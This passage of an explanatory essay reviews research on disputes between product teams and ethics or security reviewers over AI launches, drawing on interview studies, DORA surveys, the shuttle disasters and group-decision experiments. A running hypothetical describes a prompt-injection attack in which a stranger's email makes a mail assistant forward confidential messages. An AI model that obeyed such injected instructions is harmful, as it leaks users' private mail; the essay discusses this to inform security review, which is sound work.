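Ali and colleagues broadly concluded that where reviewers only advise, product managers decide. They drew on 25 interviews, 21 of them mainly with people who worked or had worked on responsible AI. Product managers controlled the time and money for testing, and reviewers met resistance when a recommendation threatened a launch date. The resistance was usually friendly. One reviewer recalled teams saying they didn't have time because they had to launch, and added that nobody was hostile. Product teams often asked for advice only after they had trained the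 model, when a serious change meant rushed work or a delay.

Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 people in product management in the United States, 80% of them in the technology industry, and surveyed 303 people in several countries. The managers mostly saw themselves as "guardrails", who uphold standards set by their superiors, rather than "gatekeepers", who make independent ethical decisions. Many thought ethics was the responsibility of specialist teams or senior management. One manager described how many teams a product passed through before release and said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this".

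That trust may be misplaced. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible-AI or AI ethics team at their company.

In the survey, 77% of respondents said a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like was a challenge for them or their team, and 37% mentioned a lack of incentives. One interviewee explained the lack of incentives by saying that promotions depended on shipping products. Respondents more often reported steps one person could take alone. About 47% considered data privacy and acted to protect it, compared with 25% who audited generative AI tools and 14% who did red teaming or similar tests. About 20% reported no action at all.

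Smith and colleagues then tested which workplace conditions were associated with these practices. After adjustment for company size and industry, respondents whose organisation had a policy on generative AI had 14.4 times the odds of reporting red teaming or similar tests. The paper describes this as making the practice up to 14 times more likely, which overstates it, because odds compare the people who do something with those who don't. If 5% of people without a policy ran such tests, 14.4 times the odds would mean about 43% of people with one did, or between eight and nine times the share. The result also doesn't show that the policy caused the testing, since a cautious company may adopt both.

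The survey is also weak evidence about launches. Only 49% of respondents described themselves as product managers, and 24% worked in product marketing. People who used generative AI in their everyday work could take part even if they didn't build anything with it. None of the eight practices analyzed was delaying or stopping a release.

The case against the gatekeeper view therefore rests mainly on the interviews, but managers have a reason to say that responsibility lies above them. Google funded the research, and a large California technology company sent the call for interviewees to its employees and partners, though with an assurance that it wouldn't see the data. Smith and colleagues recognise that it is difficult to take everyone's account at face value, because if engineers believe that product managers decide, and product managers believe that executives do, it isn't clear who is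 responsible. They also warn against using their findings to expect less of product managers.

A product manager can look like a gatekeeper to a reviewer and still lack the power to grant a long delay. The manager needs no special authority to keep an existing launch date, so a reviewer's late recommendation fails by default. Moving the date is harder because senior leaders often set it. In the interviews by Ali and colleagues, leaders chose launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. Ahlawat and colleagues found that sympathetic executives sometimes helped push fixes through against the wishes of product leaders, so a reviewer who has persuaded only the product manager may also need an executive's support.

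### The personal cost of objecting

Escalating a dispute carries risks for the reviewer. Ali and colleagues call the people they studied "ethics entrepreneurs", adapting sociologists' term for people who try to change an organisation's rules from the inside. These reviewers had no formal authority, so they relied on personal relationships and persuasion. One of them, called Dave in the paper, would find out who had the most influence on a product team before deciding whom to invite to a presentation. Frequent reorganisations broke up these relationships, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

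Dave started the AI ethics work at a company he later left. He expected that if a serious problem surfaced near a launch, he would be the one to find it and would have to blow the whistle without protection. He said people in that position are often too junior to decide whether to stop a product. Another reviewer said it was "a risky thing to do" to push loudly for slowing or stopping work.

Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many declined, some citing non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. This could bias the sample in either direction, since people with a grievance may be keener to talk, while those who saw the worst disputes may be barred from discussing them. One of the few interviewees who worked outside ethics, a director, had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said that ethical issues "rarely surface" at the company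 because it was well managed, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of it for racial bias in its algorithms.

Formal authority was rarer still a few years earlier. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports on interviews in late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organisations, and found that companies mostly acted on AI harms when the press or regulators forced them to. Responsibility was unclear, so the work often fell to whoever cared about it. Eleven of the 26 did it voluntarily, outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Some got attention in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, found out.

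The researchers also held a workshop at a machine learning conference, where people from industry, universities, government and civil society discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from employees with whistleblower protection to oversight committees and board members, to have a veto that nobody could overrule. By contrast, the reviewers who spoke to Ahlawat and colleagues said they weren't qualified to make the final decision. The difference may be partly because the workshop groups were asking whether a system should exist at all, and didn't have to work with the product team afterwards. Dave's experience suggests another reason. A junior reviewer with a final veto would also be blamed for using it or for not using it.

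Engineers who object to their own team's work have even less formal standing. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people about ethical concerns they had had with software and interviewed 21 of them. The survey ran from May to August 2022 and covered all kinds of software. The most common concerns were military use, privacy, advertising and surveillance. Engineers found it easiest to get a bug fixed and hardest to change anything that the company's business depended on. The respondents volunteered because they had a concern to report, so their answers can't show how common such concerns are.

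One engineer had experienced both reactions. When he reported an error in a simulation of construction cranes, the company investigated immediately because several serious crane accidents had made everyone nervous. On another project, he warned that rounding down map coordinates would wrongly deny some people flood insurance, and he suggested flagging properties near the boundary for a further check. The client said she didn't care. His manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work, so he quit.

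A few engineers held up a release without a formal veto. One believed that a rushed update to hospital software would endanger patients, so he refused to do it and told a manager to discipline or fire him. Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary. Few people can risk their jobs this way. Engineers said that savings or family support made it easier to object, while dependants, debts or a work visa tied to the job made it harder. Some also found it harder to raise a concern with a friendly boss.

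IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a 2024 survey of 421 developers by researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. In the survey, 74% said they would build a tool or feature that restricted certain human freedoms, and more than half had regretted the social effects of a project at their current company. The 74% were predicting their response to a hypothetical request, and people may behave differently when a real one comes with a deadline and a manager waiting.

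### Newer studies of teams building with language models

Most of this fieldwork predates the spread of AI agents, which can send messages or change files without waiting for a person's approval. Ahlawat and colleagues finished their interviews in July 2023, when most language-model products only produced text or images for someone to look at. When an agent causes harm, responsibility is harder to assign because there may be no employee or user who approved the action.

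Some evidence suggests that builders themselves hold back when they can't settle who is responsible for a model's mistakes. For *To LLM, or Not to LLM*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) interviewed 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies, then went back to 15 of them to refine the analysis. Participants were comfortable with a model that acted as a tool, making suggestions while a person decided. They became uneasy when it acted more like a teammate and nobody could say who would answer for its mistakes. Teams then narrowed the model's task or added a human check, and they often dropped the idea if neither made responsibility clear. One engineer said the breakthrough came from "making the role clearer" rather than from improving the model.

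For the mail assistant, this reasoning would favour drafting replies over sending them, which a security reviewer might also ask for. It lets reviewers object without relying on regulation, quality or a crisis, by asking the product team to name the person who will answer for a wrongly sent email. But Vishwarupe and colleagues don't say how many features teams abandoned, and some of their examples concern employees using models in their own work. Participants may also have overstated their caution because they were explaining it to university researchers.

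Interviews with security staff about reviewing such features are harder to find. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) draws on 19 people who evaluate products built on language models, but it lists researchers, designers, engineers, data scientists and marketers, and no security staff. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) records a discussion among practitioners concerned with the security of software supply chains, the outside code and tools that go into a product. They talked about language models mainly as aids for their own developers, and some compared the technology to a train that nobody could stop.

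Ethics staff, at least, thought security reviewers had a stronger position than their own. Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed wanted a formal process of their own, like the checks for security and privacy.

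## Studies of security teams: how objections come to be seen as obstruction

Security staff have the formal checks that ethics reviewers wanted, but they are also nicknamed the "department of no". A project at CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, found that they are still stereotyped as "the people who say no". For *It's Scary…It's Confusing…It's Dull*, Haney and Lutters (2018) interviewed 28 people who promote good security practice in industry, universities, government and non-profits, according to a NIST summary (2019). These advocates often had to overcome a belief that security is scary, confusing, and either dull or irrelevant.

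Most field research on security teams' reputation for obstruction covers ordinary software or a company's security as a whole, so it can't show how often security reviewers delay AI launches. It does help explain how a disagreement about a flaw becomes a complaint about the person who found it.

### Why product teams put off the review

In *Security Dialogues*, Ashenden and Lawrence (2016) describe working with an organisation that wanted better relations between its security staff and the rest of the business. They held six preliminary interviews, then ran three workshops of three days each, for 18 participants in all.

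Developers there were wary of showing a new idea to security staff, who they expected would shout it down. One interviewee called this "shooting the baby". Developers felt that security staff were judging them and that the review was one more hurdle. Security staff asked only the questions that the formal process required, and developers answered those and volunteered nothing else, so the reviewers had an incomplete picture of the risks.

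In one exercise, the security practitioners at the workshops imagined themselves as a project team and easily listed the advantages of contacting security late. The project would go faster and cost less, the team could claim ignorance of the requirements, and it might get approval anyway for political reasons. It was "easier to seek forgiveness than permission". These were guesses about other people's motives, and people who feel ignored may guess uncharitably. But an employee outside security had said something similar in the interviews, comparing security practitioners to "a rock in a stream, we just flow round you". One practitioner also pointed out that project managers seldom got into trouble over poor security.

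### From a finding to a complaint

A team that puts off the review gets its findings when they take the most work to fix. If the reviewer of the mail assistant objects to automatic replies at the design stage, the product team rewrites a paragraph of a plan. A week before launch, the same objection requires new engineering work and makes the team miss a launch date that marketing has already announced. The evidence for the objection hasn't changed, but the reviewer is now the person who brings the bad news, and it is easy to forget that the team delayed the review.

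Some reviewers also benefit from getting involved late in a project. In the final workshop, Ashenden and Lawrence asked participants how their power changed over the life of a project. About half thought it rose just before a system went live, because "if they need help at the last minute, they become more pliant". The others disagreed. All the participants believed they had less formal power than other staff during the rest of the project, so a reviewer has some reason to save an objection for the end. A product team that notices this will reasonably suspect that the next late objection is a power play.

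The two sides then have to compare the known cost of a delay with an uncertain harm. Suppose a month's delay would cost the company $500,000 and a serious leak would cost $20 million. The delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of a leak by at least 2.5 percentage points. The product team can document the $500,000, but nobody can be confident whether the delay would lower the chance by one point or five.

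Experienced security executives can't do this calculation either. In *Perfect is the Enemy of Good*, Ruth, Rivera and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 current and former chief information security officers from technology, finance, health care and higher education in the United States between June and September 2023. Several said they couldn't measure what mattered most, and one asked how anyone could "quantify something that doesn't happen".

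Colleagues who can't check an estimate judge the person who made it. The security chiefs knew this and limited what they asked for, so that other executives wouldn't dismiss them as "crying wolf". Like the ethics staff who trimmed their requests in advance, they probably kept some objections to themselves.

One of the security chiefs described an accountant who complained that the security team was trying to trick staff with a fake phishing email during a busy season. The email was a real attack, and her phishing test wasn't due for another three days.

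Neither side bears the consequences the other faces. A security reviewer doesn't usually lose revenue or miss a target when a launch slips. If the feature later leaks data, much of the harm falls on customers and on the people who handle the incident, perhaps after the product manager has changed jobs. Ruth and colleagues report that other teams received no direct reward for secure practices. One security chief said it was hard to ask engineers to set aside work that might make money and do work that would cost money instead.

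The two sides then start to question each other's motives. The product team thinks the reviewer says no because the reviewer loses nothing by it, and the reviewer thinks the same about the team's yes. Both are partly right, so the accusations are hard to dismiss. Executives can also take a side. Google reportedly told ethics staff not to get in the way of its AI products, and Meta's chief executive, according to a court filing, favoured a "non-censorship" framing for the company's companion chatbots.

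### Having to prove that something is unsafe

The reviewer may then have to prove that the feature is dangerous, instead of the product team having to show that it is safe. The best-documented case of this reversal comes from spaceflight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares the loss of the space shuttle Columbia that year with the loss of Challenger in 1986.

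On the evening before Challenger's launch, 34 people at three sites held a conference call about the forecast of unusually cold weather. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster motors, feared that the cold would affect the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. They recommended a delay and a minimum launch temperature of 53 degrees Fahrenheit. A NASA manager replied, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?"

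Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, knew that the cold was outside previous experience but had no data to quantify the danger. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer, voted without the engineers and withdrew the recommendation. When a NASA official asked whether anyone had anything to add, nobody spoke. Engineers who still objected testified later that management's authority had intimidated them and that they had lacked the numbers to go on arguing.

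Columbia's engineers faced a worse version of the same demand. After a piece of foam hit the shuttle during launch, they asked for images of the damage. Managers told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the images but didn't explain how. They also had to prove that the strike threatened the flight, which they could do only with the images.

The mail assistant's reviewer could end up in a similar position. If the product team rejects the 2% failure rate because it comes from a laboratory, the reviewer needs evidence from attacks on real users, which the company can collect only by launching.

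### A team that fixed the bugs and kept its habits

These disputes would be less bitter if product teams dealt with security earlier. *Penetration Tests a Turning Point in Security Practices?* (Türpe, Kocksch and Poller, 2016) reports a year-long study of whether an audit would lead one team to do so. The team had 37 members on three continents and made a web dashboard for business data at a large software company. Outside consultants spent two months attacking the product and reading its code, and later trained 23 of the members in a three-day workshop.

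The consultants reported 56 vulnerabilities, 24 of them critical. The team had fixed 4% before the workshop and fixed about 77% in the two months after it. Türpe and colleagues couldn't tell whether the workshop or the release schedule caused the increase. They interviewed 14 team members six to ten months later. When asked who was responsible for the product's security, one person answered, "All of us [are responsible], or not?" The team members were more aware of security but could name hardly any change in how they worked. One of the seven subteams had added a few general security questions to its checklist.

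Nobody in this account was hostile to security. Most of the developers who answered a questionnaire before the workshop were looking forward to it. Managers pushed for fixes to reduce the number of open vulnerabilities, but thought developers should handle security in new features themselves. The developers expected no credit for this work ("If we did not do it, nobody would notice," one said) and got no extra time for it.

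In *Can security become a routine?*, Poller, Kocksch and colleagues (2017) analyse the team more fully. The team handled the vulnerabilities in a "stabilization routine" separate from feature development, which did not change. Members agreed that something needed to change but defended the organisational structure that prevented change.

The study covers one team, and fewer than half of its members answered either questionnaire. Still, it suggests that product teams deal more readily with an objection they can close as a ticket than with one about how they design features. Prompt injection is mostly a design problem. If a developer blocks the particular message that fooled the mail assistant and closes the ticket, the assistant will still read strangers' mail and send replies. But a reviewer who reopens the matter will seem to be changing the requirements after the team has met them.

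### How exceptions become the standard

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term *normalization of deviance* to describe how an organisation repeatedly accepts departures from its own standards until they seem normal. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), she wrote most of the chapter of the Columbia report that applies the idea to the Challenger and Columbia shuttle accidents.

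The shuttle's designers hadn't expected foam to break off the fuel tank and hit the spacecraft. When the shuttle came home safely after the first strike, engineers concluded that the design could tolerate the damage, and NASA kept flying. Following that precedent, NASA treated later strikes as evidence that the shuttle was behaving as predicted, and each safe return helped justify the next flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compares NASA's notion of normal experience to "an elastic waistband" that stretched to fit larger and larger problems.

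NASA's official labels for foam strikes changed too. It had classed earlier strikes by foam from one part of the tank as in-flight anomalies, but in October 2002 it gave the largest strike so far a lower status. Managers later postponed the deadline for dealing with it until after Columbia's next flight. Columbia broke up at the end of that flight, killing its crew of seven.

The people involved mostly followed procedure, and each flight passed formal review. The board rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because someone playing that game knows they may be about to die, while NASA's managers believed each decision was sound.

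Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, applied Vaughan's idea to LLM products in his essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He argues that companies let models take important actions on the basis of unreliable output. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, and the companies relax their guard or drop human oversight because "it worked last time". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, endorsed the essay and asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused a headline-grabbing loss. Shostack (2026), who writes about threat modeling, also recommended it in *Secure By Design roundup* and said people were coming to accept defences for AI that would be shocking in any other context.

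For the mail assistant, the process might begin with a risk acceptance that expires after three months. No one reports a leak, so the executive renews it. Another team then builds a calendar assistant with a 3% failure rate and points out that the company already ships a product with a 2% rate. A reviewer who objects to the 3% is now asking for something stricter than normal practice, so the objection looks unreasonable.

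A few months without a reported leak are even weaker evidence than NASA's safe flights. Foam came off the tank without an attacker causing it, so each flight tested the shuttle to some extent. The assistant may not have faced any attackers in that time, or victims may not have noticed a leak.

The idea can also be applied too broadly, since companies sometimes learn that a risk is smaller than they feared and have good reason to relax a rule. Rehberger judges companies from their products, whereas the Columbia investigators had NASA's internal records. One way to tell learning from drift is to check whether anyone tested the risk before relaxing the rule. Foam had come off the tank repeatedly, but NASA never tested what would happen if this foam hit the front edge of a wing.

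### When reviewers do get in the way

Product teams are sometimes right that a reviewer is obstructing them. Security rules take time and patience, and people have limited amounts of both. In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the effort and benefits to themselves against what they thought the company would gain or lose. They complied up to a limit, beyond which compliance fell. Beautement and colleagues call this limit the compliance budget and argue that companies should manage it as carefully as money.

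The slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, which discuss the paper, note that the effort people expect a rule to take matters more than the measurable effort, and that it adds up over the day's tasks. A reviewer who sends the mail assistant's team 40 minor findings may therefore use up the team's goodwill before mentioning the forwarded messages. To get the team to act on that serious finding, the company may have to let some of the minor ones go.

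Later research supports the basic point. *"Comply or Die" Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) analysed interviews with 126 employees about why they broke security rules, and found that they saw security as conflicting with their productive work. *Lacking the Tools and Support to Fix Friction* (Hielscher, Schöps and colleagues) cites research suggesting that employees who get around security measures do so to protect their own productivity and their employer's. This research concerns everyday rules, such as those on passwords. Although product teams have more power than most employees and can sometimes get a rule changed, they also have deadlines to meet.

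Blanket restrictions are especially disruptive. Ruth and colleagues discussed tools that let only approved software run on employees' computers. These tools stop many attacks, but they also stop network engineers from doing legitimate work. One security chief kept the restriction and staffed a very fast approval process, because engineers needed the software "now. Not in half an hour". Another decided against the restriction, and a third let people request administrator access when they needed it. One security chief also discovered that employees were using many programs the security team didn't know about for legitimate purposes. A ban on the mail assistant could add to that problem by leading employees to paste confidential mail into a consumer chatbot, where the reviewer couldn't see it.

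Vague warnings also obstruct, because the product team can't tell what would satisfy the reviewer. A few practitioners in Ashenden and Lawrence's workshops admitted they were "not able to articulate the risks we are taking". The consultant who trained the dashboard team was good at explaining attacks but rarely joined the developers' discussions of fixes. He told them to "trust no one" and spoke of security as something that was either there or not, a standard that would prevent any LLM integration that reads strangers' text from launching.

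Security chiefs dislike receiving such demands themselves. When an insurer asked one to attest that the company dealt with critical vulnerabilities within 24 hours, the chief answered "no, nobody can". Others complained that services that rate suppliers' security produced huge numbers of false alarms.

Many of the 16 security executives also thought too much security was a mistake. One said that a company with a perfect score on a security rating was probably overspending and might be "blocking the business in some cases". All 16 said that part of their job was to help the business meet its goals. "Department of no" therefore seems an outdated description, at least of executives. But the executives were describing their own attitudes, and some were recruited through the researchers' contacts. A security chief who sees the job as helping the chief executive may also block too little.

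According to Ruth and colleagues' summary, *Security Managers Are Not the Enemy Either* (Reinfelder, Landwirth and Benenson, 2019) found that security managers cared whether employees could use security measures easily, but their organisations had no structure for involving employees in planning. Managers may also lack practice in asking open questions. Security practitioners at the workshops found the session on this skill the hardest. They worried that open questions would seem unprofessional and said hard questions were quicker and easier to ask.

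### Telling a sound objection from a reflexive one

The mail assistant's team can act on a reviewer's objection if it specifies who would get hurt and how. For example, a reviewer might report that a stranger who knows a user's address can make the assistant forward confidential mail, and that this happened in 4 of 200 runs. The team can repeat that test and argue about the result, which it can't do if the reviewer only says "AI agents aren't secure."

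A sound objection also includes a condition for approval. For example, the reviewer might agree to the launch if the assistant can write only to people already in the conversation and the attack then fails in a new set of runs. The two sides should agree on the number of runs beforehand, since no number of runs can rule out a failure. A reviewer who accepts 200 runs and later asks for 2,000 should give a new reason.

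The product team should help write the condition. Ashenden and Lawrence take this idea from medicine, where about half of patients don't follow their treatment as recommended, but patients are much more likely to follow a treatment they helped plan. Workshop participants gave positive feedback, though the forms couldn't show whether anyone behaved differently afterwards.

If an objection would apply equally to every LLM integration the company has shipped, the reviewer is objecting to company policy and should raise it with the executives who set it. Holding up one team's launch over the objection will look arbitrary, even if the reviewer is right about the policy.

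None of these signs is conclusive. Boisjoly's warning lacked the most obvious one because he had no test result, but he and his colleagues could say what worried them and at what temperature they would agree to launch. Columbia's engineers could name the evidence that would settle the question. When a reviewer names that evidence and managers refuse to collect it, the managers can't fairly count its absence against the objection.

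## Surveys, statistics and trials: which review methods work

Interviews and field studies can explain why product teams avoid reviewers, but they can't show whether reviews prevent harm. The best-known figures on approval come from DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*. DORA, which Google has owned since 2018, is a research programme that studies how companies build and release software. DevOps is the practice of having the people who write software also help run it.

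### What DORA found about outside approval

Almost 1,000 people answered the 2019 survey. About 30% worked in development and 26% in DevOps or a related job. Only 3% worked in product management and 1%, or about ten people, in information security.

In the survey, DORA asked how often a team released changes, how long finished code took to reach users, how long the team took to restore a broken service, and what share of its changes failed. It then sorted the teams into four groups. The bottom group, 12% of teams, released changes between once a month and once every six months, and 46–60% of its changes failed. In the other three groups, the typical failure rate was 0–15%.

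Some companies required a senior manager or a change advisory board, a committee from outside the team, to approve significant changes. Respondents at these companies were 2.6 times as likely to be in the bottom group. If half of all teams had such a rule, about 17% of those teams would be in the bottom group, compared with 7% of the rest. DORA found no evidence that formal approval went with a lower failure rate. Its data also supported the theory that waiting for approval could do damage by leading teams to release changes less often and in bigger batches, which fail more. But teams that clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times as likely to be in the top group.

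The 2019 report recommends peer review, in which another member of the team approves each change, but didn't test it separately. The evidence for peer review comes from the book *Accelerate* (2018) by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, which used survey data from 2014 to 2017. Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software, quotes the book's finding that outside approval "had no correlation with change fail rate" in *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*. In the book, teams that used peer review and teams with no approval process both delivered software better than teams that needed outside approval, so the result gives little support to any particular kind of review.

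Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a review of financial firms by a UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, which found that boards approved over 90% of the major changes they considered. Some hadn't rejected one in all of 2019. The review covered about a million changes, according to Kosli, which sells software for documenting changes. A high approval rate could mean that a board is useless, or that its reputation for strictness makes teams fix their problems before applying.

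*The New Change Management*, from the market research firm Forrester, reports a more mixed result. Sending every change to a board had no link with failure rates or availability (how reliably a service stays up). But the link between effective change management and better availability was among the strongest correlations in the research. Forrester criticizes companies that put low-risk changes through the same heavy process as dangerous ones.

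### Why this doesn't settle the argument over gates

DORA defines the bottom group in its survey partly by slow releases. Waiting for approval slows releases, so some of the 2.6 figure follows from that definition.

Cause and effect may also run the other way, since DORA observes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. Companies with unreliable software would then have more approval boards even where the boards help, just as people who take medicine are on average sicker than people who don't. The report concludes that extra approvals make matters worse, but a survey that asks each person once can't separate the two explanations. Company size could matter too. Organisations with more than 5,000 employees did worse, which DORA attributed partly to heavy processes and partly to systems whose parts depend too closely on one another.

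The respondents also estimated their own teams' performance, so someone who resents the approval board may judge its results harshly. When Google Cloud presented DORA's research, it encouraged teams to treat the findings as hypotheses and test them with experiments in their own setting.

The larger problem for launch reviews is that DORA counts a change as failed only if it degrades a service and then needs a remedy such as a patch or a rollback. Suppose the mail assistant from the earlier example goes live and forwards confidential messages in 2% of attacks. The service stays up and nobody complains, so the launch counts as a success until someone discovers the leak and the company repairs it. A chatbot that responds badly to a suicidal user might never appear in the failure rate. A gate could therefore prevent many such harms without changing any of DORA's four measures.

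DORA's current advice is milder than the slogans drawn from it. Its *Streamlining change approval* recommends peer review and automated tests for individual changes, and warns against treating all changes alike. But it keeps a role for boards in decisions that need senior sign-off, such as trade-offs between "time-to-market and business risk". The dispute over the mail assistant's automatic replies calls for that kind of decision. Peer review would be a weak substitute for a board there, because the colleague who approves the code has the same launch date as the person who wrote it.

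The survey evidence mostly agrees with the field studies where the security reviewer's case is strongest. DORA's *State of DevOps 2018* (2018) lists bringing security into development earlier among the practices associated with high performance. That supports consulting the reviewer at the design stage, but doesn't show whether the reviewer should be able to block the launch.

### More code for the same reviewers

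Harvey and DeBellis (2025), in *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, describe DORA's latest annual survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, 90% of whom used AI at work. Greater AI use was associated with faster delivery but less stable software, whereas the previous year's survey had linked it to slower delivery. According to *State of AI Native Delivery 2026* (2026), a report by the software vendor Encore, DORA's 2024 estimates linked each 25% increase in AI adoption to a 1.5% fall in delivery throughput and a 7.2% fall in stability.

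These results are about using AI to write software, whether or not the product itself includes a language model. They matter to a launch review because they suggest that reviewers will face more changes, and less stable ones. Anthropic merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day by September, according to figures that the technology writer Jennifer Riggins quotes in Coelho's *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (2026). No committee can read that many, so automated checks have to handle most of them and people have to decide which few to examine closely. Harvey and DeBellis likewise argue that more changes bring instability unless a team has strong automated testing and fast feedback.

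The 2025 figures are already old for this purpose, as Riggins notes that 61% of developers in that survey had never interacted with an AI agent. There won't be a 2026 edition, and Circei (2026), in *DORA Is Pausing the Survey*, reports that DORA is moving towards interviews and observation. Circei runs a company that sells software metrics, so he has an interest in what replaces the survey, but he makes a fair point that developers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are weak evidence.

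### How many organisations check AI before deployment

Surveys of AI security mostly measure whether a review exists. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* found that 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. Of all the organisations surveyed, 40% reviewed their tools periodically, 24% reviewed them once, and roughly a third had no process.

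A one-time review is a poor fit for AI features because the model can change after sign-off. By that standard, only the 40% are doing what the technology requires. The survey doesn't establish how thorough the reviews were or whether a bad result could block a feature.

The sample is also unusual. AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences* describes 804 respondents in 92 countries, including company executives, academics and public-sector security leaders. Many were presumably thinking of tools their organisation buys for its own staff, and an organisation can assess those without reviewing any feature it sells. The World Economic Forum wrote the report with Accenture, a consultancy that sells security services and benefits when more organisations want assessments.

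Individuals report less assessment than organisations do. In the survey by Smith and colleagues of people in and around product management, only 14% reported red teaming or similar tests. The two surveys covered different people and used different questions, but their results are compatible, because a company can have an assessment process that few of the people building its products take part in.

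### Workshops that changed what developers did

Surveys compare organisations that already differ in many ways. In a trial, researchers change something and observe what happens next. The security researcher Charles Weir and his colleagues have tried this with software teams.

*Interventions for Long-Term Software Security* (2020) reports on six hours of workshops given over three months to developers at three organisations, without relying on security specialists. Participants were interviewed before the workshops, straight afterwards and a year later. Teams with little or no security experience improved, and the improvement lasted. This is encouraging, because the dashboard team that Türpe and colleagues followed had fixed its bugs after a workshop but barely changed its habits. However, three organisations is a very small sample.

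*Incorporating Software Security* (2023), by Weir, Ingolf Becker and Lynne Blair, reports a later trial of workshops with 88 developers at eight organisations. The developers identified threats to their products, which they did with little help, and worked out how to promote security improvements to the product managers who set priorities. The workshops worked best for groups with limited security expertise, and when the development team's own leaders ran them.

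A workshop like this might lead a developer on the mail assistant to notice in the first week that strangers can write to the inbox. The team could then drop automatic replies before marketing announced them, avoiding a dispute. Catching problems this early is probably the most useful lesson from the trials for a company with a small security staff.

These results are much less informative about the week before launch. The researchers judged success from interviews and recorded discussions and didn't count the vulnerabilities that reached users. There was no control group, so it is hard to tell how much the teams would have improved anyway. Developers who have learned to argue for security can also still be overruled.

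### Real dissenters and appointed ones

Some companies assign someone to argue against a launch. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers tested whether an assigned critic works as well as a person who really disagrees. People who faced a real dissenter produced more and better solutions than people who faced a devil's advocate. The researchers tried three kinds of advocate: one whose own opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it. None was as effective as the real dissenter, including the advocate who believed the position but was known to have been told to argue it.

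In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey report a similar result from 201 employees and managers, who are closer to the people at a launch meeting. They worked in groups of three. In some groups everyone began with the same preference, while in others one member disagreed. Groups usually look for information that supports what they already want, and real disagreement reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did.

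An appointed critic may still be better than none. David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared devil's advocacy with consensus in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986). Groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations, but the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more eager to keep working together. A company that chooses a review process by asking product teams how they like it may therefore end up with the worse one.

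A security reviewer may sincerely believe the mail assistant is dangerous, but the product team knows that finding danger is the reviewer's job and may discount the objection as it would a devil's advocate's. A reviewer who has recently approved a risky-looking feature should be harder to dismiss. So should an engineer on the product team who shares the worry, since nobody assigned that engineer to object. This is a reason to ask the team's engineers privately what they think before the meeting.

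The experiments apply only partly to product disputes, because they took place in artificial settings without a launch date, a revenue target or a vice-president in the room. Nemeth and colleagues measured the ideas people produced, not whether a group made the right decision. Security reviewers can also demonstrate a problem, which the dissenters in these studies could not. If a reviewer can make the assistant forward a confidential email in front of the team, it matters much less whether anyone thinks the reviewer is sincere. Safety reviewers more often argue from estimates, so they have more to gain from a second person who agrees with them.

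### What a gate is worth: an invented calculation

None of this research estimates the value of a gate, but an example with invented numbers shows what a company would need to know to do so. Suppose a company plans 100 AI features, 5 of which would harm users. Its gate catches 3 of those 5 and wrongly delays 10 of the 95 harmless ones.

The gate has stopped 13 features, and 10 of them were fine. To the product teams, then, about 77% of its blocks are mistakes. It still prevents most of the harm, but a gate with this many false alarms can get a reputation for obstruction.

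*D* is the average cost of a wrongful delay, and *H* is the average cost of a harmful launch. The gate saves 3*H* by preventing three harmful launches and costs 10*D* by causing ten wrongful delays, so it pays for itself when *H* is more than about 3.3 times *D*. If a delay costs $500,000, the ten delays cost $5 million, and whether the gate pays for itself depends on *H* as follows.

| Average cost of a harmful launch | Harm prevented | Cost of wrongful delays | Net result |
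|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $3 million | $5 million | Loses $2 million |
| $5 million | $15 million | $5 million | Gains $10 million |
| $20 million | $60 million | $5 million | Gains $55 million |

Expensive delays can make the gate a net loss. If each delayed feature would miss the holiday season and lose $4 million, the ten delays would cost $40 million, while preventing three $5 million harms would save only $15 million. Reviewing 100 features at $20,000 each adds another $2 million. If each delay again costs $500,000, the reviews raise the break-even cost of a harmful launch from about $1.7 million to $2.3 million.

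The answer also depends on whose losses count. If a leak costs the company $1 million and its customers another $4 million, the gate loses money when only the company's losses are counted (first row of the table) but is clearly worthwhile when customers' losses are included (second row). The product manager and the reviewer could therefore agree on every number and still disagree about whether the gate is worthwhile.

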